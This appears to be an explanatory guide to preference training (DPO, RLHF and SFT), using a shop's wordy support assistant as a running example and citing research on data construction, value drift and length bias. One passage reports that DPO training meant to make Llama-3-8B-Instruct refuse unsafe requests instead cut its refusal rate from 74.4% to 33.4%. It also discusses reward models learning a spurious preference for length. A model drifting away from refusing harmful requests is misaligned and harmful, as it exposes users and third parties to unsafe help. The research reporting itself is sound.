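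The weight directs training towards pairs the model still gets wrong. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this in small GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs. Early on, the most heavily weighted tenth of the pairs held about 11% of the accumulated weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the top tenth held 40 to 44%.

That concentration makes labelling errors more harmful. If someone has swapped the labels on one delivery pair, the other pairs push the model the opposite way, so the swapped pair keeps a low margin and a high weight while the correctly labelled pairs lose weight.

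### What β does

β controls how strongly RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a reward model scores the short answer 1 point above the long one. By the formula for the optimal model, RLHF would multiply the reference model's odds of giving the short answer rather than the long one by about 2.7 with β = 1, and by about 22,000 with β = 0.1.

DPO works the same way. To reach a margin of 2, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 20 when β is 0.1, but by 4 when β is 0.5. Beyond that margin, the pair has little influence, so a high β should leave the model closer to its starting point. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users, allows β values from 0 to 2 and uses 0.1 in its example. OpenAI describes high values as conservative and low values as aggressive.

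A low β suits a team that wants to change the model a lot and trusts its labels. If the team has only a few hundred labels, made in a hurry, a higher β limits how much labeling mistakes can harm the model.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In the third row of the table, the chosen answer has become less likely, yet the loss is just as low as in the second. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains, DPO controls the relative margin between the two answers but does not directly limit either answer's probability. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further.

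Training on preferences can make the chosen answers less likely even as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grows. When Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Few teams would train an old, small model for so long on so little data, but other researchers have seen the same pattern in larger models.

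Preference training can make even the chosen answer less likely, which *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the shape of the loss. Once the chosen answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, a small fall in the rejected answer's probability improves the loss 100 times as much as an equal rise in the chosen answer's. Training therefore shifts towards making rejected answers less likely. Because the two answers often share words and patterns, this can lower the chosen answer's probability too. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, the chosen answers first became more likely and then less likely, while answers outside the training pairs became more likely. The effect was milder when both answers started out likely, as they do in on-policy data.

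The lost probability moves to other answers. To see which ones, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

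A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always a fault. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose answers are normally worth 9 out of 10. If it is trained on pairs in which the chosen answer is worth 8 and the rejected one 6, making the chosen answers more likely would make the model worse. They estimate that about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The shop also loses nothing if probability moves from its chosen answer to another that is equally short and accurate.

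### Building an informative pair

The shop's original pair differs in much more than length. The long answer also thanks the customer, hedges about charges and mentions the courier. A better rejected answer would be, "Yes, you can still change your delivery option until we pack your order. To do that, open the order, tap the button marked Change delivery, choose the option you would like and then pay the difference." It has the same facts and tone as the short answer, but more than twice as many words.

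Shared wording between two answers helps because it focuses the update mostly on their differences. Sasaki and Sato point out that where the answers use the same tokens, the push up for the preferred answer and the push down for the other largely cancel, especially near the beginning.

Even official examples can make that difference hard to see. In OpenAI's sample pair about the weather in San Francisco, the preferred answer is more informative but also over three times as long.

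A model can also learn too little from a pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that nearly identical answers give DPO almost no signal, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds that excellent chosen answers don't help much if the rejected ones are excellent too. By contrast, *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) warns that once a model easily separates two answers of very different quality, the weight on the pair falls towards zero. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to maximise or minimise the contrast, as *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) observes.

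Part of the disagreement disappears once researchers separate wanted differences from unwanted ones. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) scores each pair by dividing the wanted difference, estimated with a reward model, by the total difference in wording and probability. Training sets with higher average scores tended to have larger gains on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, which is moderate but stronger than for any of the score's components alone.

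They also compared three ways of building pairs from the same 60,000 prompts. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Two answers from the model itself; a reward model chooses | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Answers from two other models; a reward model chooses | 14.1 | 20.0 |
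| Answers from two other models; the stronger model always wins | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last method made the smaller model worse. The trained models picked up differences in style, such as the stronger model's more frequent use of emojis. Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one doesn't always fail, since the delta learning behind Olmo 3 also does this.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues avoid stray differences by asking a stronger model to improve the model's own answer while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the edited version the preferred one. Of the four datasets they built for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edited pairs produced the best results. However, the editor needs strict instructions. In their published example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a miscount of restaurants in Paris but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".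 Additions like that would undo the shop's work on length, so the shop should tell the editor only to cut.

Minimal edits also carry a risk, because Razin and colleagues found that chosen answers lose the most probability when the model represents the two answers internally as similar. Their similarity score adds up internal representations over all the tokens, and it identified the harmful pairs better than measures based on shared words. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the collapse in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. Because the score is a sum over tokens, a short chosen answer and a much longer rejected one may score high even if their wording differs. The shop's pairs could be of this kind, so it should track the chosen answers' log-probabilities during training.

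### Pairs that leave out the trait

General preference data may not change a trait if the two answers in each pair rarely differ in it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this with opinions in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 base models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 base models (4 and 8 billion) with SFT and then on preferences. At intervals, they sampled five answers from each model to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In a check of 100 answers, its classifications matched the researchers' 92% of the time.

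Drift is the change in a stance's average probability, so a drift of +0.38 means a rise of 38 percentage points. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral stance on immigration by +0.38, most of it within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set, moved neutrality by only +0.01 and support by +0.15. These shifts match the stances in the training data, where 72% of the WildChat examples on the tested topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

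Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular public datasets, usually changed the model's stances much less. On UltraFeedback, DPO moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift", which is slightly too strong. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, increased support for climate action by 0.27. Most chosen and rejected answers in these datasets took nearly the same stance and differed in style, tone or length.

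To find out whether the data or the method was responsible, the researchers built pairs with a clear gap. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. In one experiment the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. These are the results of DPO on the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat:

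| Topic | Drift in support when supportive answers were chosen | Drift in opposition when opposing answers were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 |

Preference training can therefore change opinions that SFT has set, provided the chosen and rejected answers express different opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that DPO mainly strengthens views the model already leans towards and only partly reverses others. That fits the results on immigration better than those on abortion, where opposing pairs moved the model at least as far as supportive ones. Even a clear difference between the answers isn't always enough to move the model towards the chosen view, as its support for racism fell by 0.07 when the chosen answers supported it.

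The effect also depended on the training method. With the same immigration pairs, SimPO increased support by 0.15, while PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, left it unchanged. PPO did increase opposition to immigration by 0.37 in the Alpaca-trained Llama model. But the paper reports identical drift values for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

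Bhatia and colleagues also report that smaller values of β kept their DPO models closer to the reference model, which conflicts with the usual account that a smaller β lets the model move further away. Beta scales each DPO update as well as setting the target, so a short run with a small β might move the model less even though the target is further away. A team can test this on its own model by trying two or three values.

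For the shop, the opinion results matter most for its rule about couriers. General-purpose pairs almost never contrast an answer that sends the customer to a courier with one that doesn't, so training on more of them won't teach the rule. The pairs do differ in length, but often in the direction the shop doesn't want.

### Testing on held-out prompts

Before training, the shop should set aside some questions, preferably whole subjects such as refunds, so that the test doesn't contain near-copies of the training pairs. It can then calculate the margin on the held-out pairs, but a good margin shows only that the model separates two answers supplied to it, and the model might write neither of them itself.

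The shop therefore needs to sample new answers from the old and new models and compare them. A program can count the words, and labellers who don't know which model wrote which answer can check that the new answers haven't lost anything useful. Some of the questions should need a long answer, such as how to return a broken lamp from abroad. If the new model answers those in 15 words too, it has learned to shorten every answer, and the next batch of pairs should include questions where the longer answer is preferred.

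## Why are good example answers often not enough?

The shop could do without preference pairs. Its best writer could answer a thousand customer questions in the short style the shop wants, and SFT could train the model to imitate those answers. Researchers and developers give four reasons why this might leave the fault in place:

- SFT data contains no near misses, meaning plausible answers that the model should avoid.
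- The SFT loss scores one token at a time, while customers judge the complete reply.
- People can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write the best one.
- Answers from other people or models don't cover the mistakes that this model makes.

### What SFT rewards

In the form that Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) give in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, the SFT loss for a prompt x and an example answer y⁺ is:

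loss = −log π(y⁺ | x)

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the tokens are t₁ to tₙ, the loss is therefore also a sum:

loss = −[log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log π(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

If the model gives each of the 20 tokens in the shop's short delivery answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.1 and the model will write exactly that answer 12% of the time. The other 88% of the time, it could write rambling answers or equally short ones in different words, and the loss would be 2.1 either way.

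The loss on an example falls to zero only when the model gives that example all the probability. If several writers answered the same question differently, the model minimizes its loss by producing each answer, including the bad ones, as often as it appears in the data.

DPO's ideal is looser. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a question that has three possible answers, only two of which anybody has compared:

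| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Unrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| SFT's ideal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One of DPO's ideals | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches zero once the rejected answer has no probability and the chosen one has some. The remaining probability can go to any other answers, so a model trained with DPO may give a probability of 0.8 to an answer that nobody rated.

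That freedom lets a model give better answers than its examples. The unrated answer might be "Yes, until we pack it. Tap Change delivery in the order", which is shorter than the answer the shop chose. But it might also be "Yes, any time before it arrives", which is false, and training on the pair would not penalize it. The chosen answer has also become less likely than before training.

The example exaggerates the difference, because real training reaches neither ideal and what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. But the direction of the difference is right. In Yin and colleagues' small coding models, SFT made the chosen programs more likely, while DPO again made them less likely, even when applied after SFT.

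### Do near misses help?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes practical guides to language models, uses length to show why near misses are useful. A chosen answer paired with a slightly wordier rejected one shows more about the desired length than the chosen answer does alone.

Yin and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on six qualities of code. For security, they paired safe programs with versions to which they had added a vulnerability, so the rejected programs were near misses. SFT used only the safe programs. The table gives four of the results for their largest Qwen model (7 billion parameters).

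| Measure (%) | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within five attempts | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| Secure programs | 70.2 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 86.4 |
| Correct programs more efficient than a baseline | 80.8 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 85.9 |
| Correct programs simpler than a baseline | 30.0 | 96.2 | 63.2 | 97.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the security rate by more than 16 points without training on any vulnerable programs, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which did train on them, raised it by less than 2 points.

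Yin and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough when a test can confirm that an answer is right. When nobody knows the best answer, as with fast or short code, they expect DPO after SFT to find better answers than the examples. Their evidence is weak for speed. Adding DPO raised the share of correct programs that were efficient in five of six models, but the number of test problems with an efficient, correct solution rose in only four models, by one or two problems out of 500, and fell by 13 in another. For concise code, the quality closest to the shop's complaint, they report that SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone.

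### Delta learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), provides stronger evidence for contrast. It argues that a pair can improve a model even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected answer is worse.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining pairs. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, which isn't surprising, since it was imitating worse models. DPO on the same answers, paired with even weaker ones, raised the average to 64.5.

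They also tested a pure matter of style, the number of bold headings in an answer, on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

When the preferred answer in each pair had three headings and the other had two, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in the data had more than three. When the preferred answer had two, the model used fewer headings than either answer in the pair. DPO had taught the model to use more or fewer headings, and the model went past the preferred number. If the shop always prefers 20-word answers to 40-word ones, it could end up with answers shorter than any it approved. SFT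 can overshoot too, as the result for nine headings shows.

Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can work in a simple classifier trained on labels from two teachers. Each teacher's labels pull the classifier partly towards the truth and partly towards that teacher's errors. Subtracting the worse teacher's pull from the better teacher's leaves a net pull towards the truth. Some error remains, but in a model with many parameters it rarely lines up with the classifier's own mistakes. Training for too long can still teach the classifier the teachers' remaining errors.

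The Allen Institute used the method for Olmo 3 Think. Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7B development version that had completed SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten tests. When they gave it more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that averages 83.2, its average fell to 64.5 and it did worse on every test. When they instead paired the same answers with those of Qwen3 0.6B, which averages 35.1, and ran DPO, its average rose to 72.9. They suspect that imitating the Qwen3 32B answers hurt the model because it had already learned from better examples.

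A separate comparison followed the 7B model through the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable tasks and answers scored by an LLM judge:

| Training | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each average comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. DPO raised the model's chance of solving a competition maths problem at least once in as many as 32 attempts, so it did more than make existing successes more frequent. But while it improved reasoning, it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 77.9 to 75.9.

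Training a model to prefer the better of two answers doesn't always improve it. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 3's SFT model on answers from 21 pairings of Qwen models. Wider gaps in quality gave better results until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Training the SFT model to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than anything the SFT model wrote, and DPO made both less likely, so the researchers think the training may have taught it to avoid good behaviour.

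### Tokens and whole answers

SFT adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer. DPO relies on the same sum, so the objection that SFT works token by token is weaker than it sounds.

Good example answers are often not enough because nobody has judged the alternatives to them. Suppose the shop's example begins "Yes, until we pack it". Changing "Yes" to "Sure" does no harm, but changing "pack" to "ship" makes the promise false. Each change replaces one word. The SFT loss on this example doesn't distinguish between them, but a person comparing two complete answers would.

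*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known argument for using SFT alone, but it also provides some of the best evidence that the token loss can mislead. Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples without any preference training and found that its loss on unseen text, measured as perplexity, didn't track the quality of its answers. They therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 questions they had kept out of training.

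SFT models with similar losses may write noticeably different answers, so a team should choose between them by judging their answers, which it can do without collecting preference pairs. RLHF also uses such judgments to change the model.

### Judging and writing

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) makes the best-known case that judging answers is easier than writing them. Even skilled annotators write in very different ways, and a model trained to imitate them learns their worst answers along with their best. Its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". Yet annotators may recognise an excellent answer that they couldn't have written themselves.

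SFT carries uneven writing into the model because its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture of answers in its training data. If a tenth of the shop's examples come from an employee who rambles, the model should ramble about a tenth of the time. As evidence, Meta's researchers plotted successive versions of their model and found that RLHF gradually removed the worst answers. They didn't measure whether people judge answers more consistently than they write them, and said only that this was "arguably" true.

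The cap matters less now that models write most training examples, but it still exists. When Geng and colleagues ran further SFT on Tülu 3's SFT model with answers from Qwen models of different sizes, it improved only if the Qwen model was stronger. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B Qwen model, which was about as good as the Tülu model, helped more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. However, the Tülu model had already had SFT on strong examples, which may have left little for more SFT to add.

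People also differ in how well they judge writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) asked expert and lay readers to compare literary passages by human writers with passages from prompted AI models. The experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, and the lay readers preferred it 44% of the time. Raters who can't write well may therefore miss the difference between good and bad writing, especially if the bad writing is ornate.

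Even when judging answers is easier than writing them, a team can use people's judgment without training on pairs. It can sample several answers from a model, ask people to choose the best and run SFT on the chosen answers. This gives the team better examples but discards the rejected answers.

### The model's own mistakes

During SFT, the model learns to predict each token of an example from the tokens before it in that example. If all the shop's examples are short, the model learns how to continue openings such as "Yes, until we". If it begins a real answer with "Thank you for reaching out!", the examples haven't shown it what should come next, so it will probably continue as it would have before SFT.

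*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a trade-off between training on examples from other sources and training on the model's own outputs, called on-policy data. Examples from other sources can introduce behaviour that the model wouldn't reliably produce by itself. On-policy data lets training correct the model in the situations it gets into, but mostly improves behaviour it can already produce.

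This argument supports using on-policy data rather than preference training in general, because DPO on other models' answers has much the same limitation as SFT.

Several results favour on-policy pairs, which are built from the current model's own answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, DPO on these answers can need far less data than any method limited to answers from the starting model. *CroCo* (2026) also supports this with experiments. When EuroLLM-9B was trained on its own answers, DPO came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from another model, aya-3B, DPO's gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative, though it still did better than SFT on aya-3B's answers.

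Other results depend on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran DPO on three models, using either UltraFeedback's fixed answers or each model's own. The same preference model labelled both sets. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before DPO | Fixed answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
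| Zephyr 7B, after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama 3's own answers were three times as effective as the fixed ones. Zephyr's own answers were less than half as effective as the fixed ones, and Phi-2's own answers made it slightly worse.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and its own may be too limited. Later it needs high-quality answers, which it can now write itself. Zephyr's second round of training fits this explanation. The first round, on fixed answers, brought it to 20.8. A second round on its own answers then raised it to 33.3, while a second round on fixed answers raised it only to 23.8.

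The shop's instruct model has already had preference training, so its starting point is closer to Llama 3's. It therefore makes sense to look for pairs in that model's own answers. But other models' answers can be enough for some purposes, since the pairs for Olmo 3 Think came entirely from Qwen models and still worked.

### The case for examples alone

The strongest challenge to preference training is what Zhou and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skill it needs, and that later training mostly teaches it a style. If this is right, a modest set of consistent examples should be enough.

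"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested how well a model could answer after training on a small set of carefully chosen examples. The researchers trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 750 questions and answers from online forums and wikiHow, plus 250 other examples, most of which they wrote. They varied the questions as widely as they could but kept the style of the answers uniform. On 300 new prompts, people rated the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Bard's 58% of the time and those of OpenAI's DaVinci003 65% of the time. All three were finished products, and DaVinci003 had received RLHF. LIMA also beat a model trained on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples.

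Ties count in LIMA's favour in these figures, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The rival products started from different base models, so the study doesn't show what preference training would have added to LIMA. OpenAI's InstructGPT comparison, which used a single base model, favoured RLHF.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) looked directly for the style that training adds. The researchers had a trained assistant write an answer, then checked at each token what its base model would have written next. On average, 77.7% of the assistant's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5 to 7% of tokens were ones the base model was unlikely to choose. These tokens were more common near the start of an answer, and most were stylistic, such as "However", "Remember" and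 the "Thank" in "Thank you for reaching out!"

They then tried to get the same effect without fine-tuning, by placing a system prompt and three carefully styled examples before the user's question. With this prompt, some base models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions, including Llama 2 70B Chat, which had received both SFT and RLHF.

The prompting result was narrower than it first appeared. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the test on more models and found that the prompted base models fell short of the official instruct versions in all but two cases, both from the original study. They did much worse on the second turn of a conversation, perhaps because the prompt's examples covered only one turn.

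The token counts are still informative, but "superficial" is a misleading word for what they measure, because these are the tokens a shop objects to when it dislikes its assistant's manner. In the shop's 75-token answer, 5 to 7% is about four or five tokens. If one of them is the opening "Thank", the reply starts with a pleasantry and is more likely to be long and polite.

Recent research measures how little information adaptation takes. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a target score δ when it can use the model's weights θ:

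C = min{length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ}

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so the researchers built short programs from compressed examples, prompts or small changes to the weights, and measured their size. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to a high standard. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained usually took megabytes or gigabytes, but after later training, it took several orders of magnitude less. The later training had evidently made existing abilities much easier to reach.

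Preference training may also change more than style. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training altered weights in the early layers and changed how models related a question to a text, which affected the quality of their judgments. This is evidence against the view that training changes only style, but it doesn't show that preference training caused the change. The kilobyte figures don't show that either, since a change that takes little information to describe could come from example answers or from preference pairs.

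The evidence that SFT can improve tone is stronger than its critics usually admit. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts preferred human prose to prompted AI prose, but they preferred the AI's writing after the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's books, a shift of 44.9 percentage points. Lay readers also preferred the fine-tuned model's writing. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had removed the clichés and awkward phrases by which experts recognised AI text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) similarly credits fine-tuning on an author's complete works with removing ChatGPT's "officious disembodied robovoice".

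This voice resembles the one in the shop's long delivery answer, and training on consistent examples removed it without any rejected answers. But a novelist's collected works are unusually consistent. SFT on an archive of support emails from forty employees would teach the model all forty styles. The shop would do better with a few hundred answers that one good editor had written or revised. Raschka would add preference training only if measurements still showed a failure that preference pairs could represent well.

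### When each reason holds

Near misses matter when a model still shows a recognisable fault after learning from good examples. If the shop's assistant keeps sending customers to the courier after training on a thousand examples that never do so, preference pairs can target that habit directly. The pairs have nothing left to correct if the examples have already removed the fault. In Yin and colleagues' test, good examples removed more than half of the insecure programs.

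Comparing whole answers helps most where a word or two can turn a good answer into a bad one, as with "pack" and "ship".

Judging answers is easier than writing them only for people who can tell which answer is better. The shop's staff can tell because they know its delivery rules, but raters from an outside vendor may not be able to. Judging has little advantage for the delivery question, because any of the staff could write the right answer in a minute. It has more of an advantage for a reply to an angry customer whose parcel is lost, because several approaches might work and few people could write the best one.

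Once a model can write some good answers as well as bad ones, its own mistakes become the best source of preference pairs. Before that, it has to be trained on example answers or pairs from other sources.

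## Does preference training make answers shorter or longer?

Preference training can make answers shorter or longer, depending on the preference pairs and the training objective. The model learns to write more if the chosen answers are usually longer than the rejected ones, and less if they are usually shorter. Most general-purpose data has favoured longer answers. Developers have tried several ways to correct for this, some of which cause new faults.

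### How wordy are finished models?

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures unnecessary text with a benchmark called YapBench. It has 304 English prompts that need only a short answer: 60 unclear messages such as "ok" or a lone "42", 126 factual questions, and 118 requests for a command or a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that answer, and its overall score is the average of its median scores in the three categories. If the shop's short delivery answer were the baseline, the long one would score about 320.

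| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 268.7 | 620.5 | 164.5 | 21 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, ranked first of 76 models for brevity, GPT-5.2 ranked ninth and GLM-4.5 ranked last. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier (the correlation with release date was 0.21). The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 comes mostly from unclear messages. When sent only "42", GPT-5.2 explained the reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and then asked for context, although the benchmark required only a request to clarify. On factual questions, the two models' medians differ by less than 14 characters.

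Borisov and colleagues also estimated the cost of the extra text by multiplying the excess tokens by each provider's price at the end of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's extra text cost the most, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. At that rate, a shop that answers 100,000 questions a month would spend about $270 a month on unnecessary text, which probably matters less than the time its customers spend reading it. These estimates depend as much on token prices as on wordiness. GPT-4 had the third-best score for length but was among the ten most expensive models because its tokens had such a high price.

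YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that its factual and coding prompts are too easy to need it. It also tests models on single messages with no system prompt, so a team that tells its model to be brief may get quite different results. People can also disagree about what the shortest sufficient answer is.

YapBench's main limitation for this question is that it compares finished products. These differ in their base models, example answers, preference data and later reinforcement learning, so their scores can't isolate the effect of any one stage. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, part of the ChatGPT family, shows that a model can go through preference training and still answer briefly.

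### Labels, judges and reward models

Researchers had linked preference training to answer length by 2023. Borisov and colleagues cite that year's Tülu 2, the Allen Institute's predecessor to Tülu 3, as a case where DPO made answers longer. Singhal and colleagues studied the correlation between length and reward in RLHF the same year. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) treats that correlation as a standard example of a reward model learning the wrong lesson from its data. *AMaPO* (2025) reports that preferred answers still tend to be the longer ones in existing preference datasets.

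LLM judges now supply many of the labels, and they don't all share this bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge should have called each pair a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the shorter answer from the share in which it preferred the longer one:

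| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The evidence that Claude prefers brevity is tentative, because it is a net difference of only six pairs. The paper lists among its main claims that all five judges prefer concise answers, but these measurements contradict that. On another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Even the judges that disliked padding could apparently tell when a short answer was incomplete.

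Judges that favor formatting could also make answers longer, even if they don't favor length itself. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs.

Reward models have changed more. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a version of the correct one expanded to about 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the short and long correct answers to the incorrect one equally often.

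An older reward model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when answers had their normal lengths, but often picked it when it was much longer. Several newer reward models were less likely to prefer a correct answer if it was long, and a short wrong answer could beat it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

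A reward model that penalises long maths solutions can still make a chatbot wordier. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the overcorrected models, still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on a more general test set, with a correlation of 0.27. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used the same reward model to train Qwen3-8B on chat prompts, and Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length. A team therefore can't rely on a test with one type of question to predict how a reward model will affect length on another.

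### Why DPO is sensitive to length

Length also affects DPO's loss, because the margin sums the changes in log-probability over all the tokens of each answer. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the standard version does not adjust for length. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A 400-token answer then gains 4 and a 100-token answer gains 1, even if they are equally good. With β set to 0.1, those gains become 0.4 and 0.1 in the margin.

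The sum doesn't favour long answers by itself. Most of the margin comes from the 400-token answer, whether training makes its tokens more likely because it was chosen or less likely because it was rejected. DPO can therefore amplify whichever length preference the pairs contain, which in most public datasets is a preference for longer answers.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* that training towards a long chosen answer teaches the model to write long answers, but training away from a long rejected answer doesn't guarantee that it will write the short chosen answer. The probability can move to other answers instead. This is plausible, given that DPO often makes even the chosen answer less likely.

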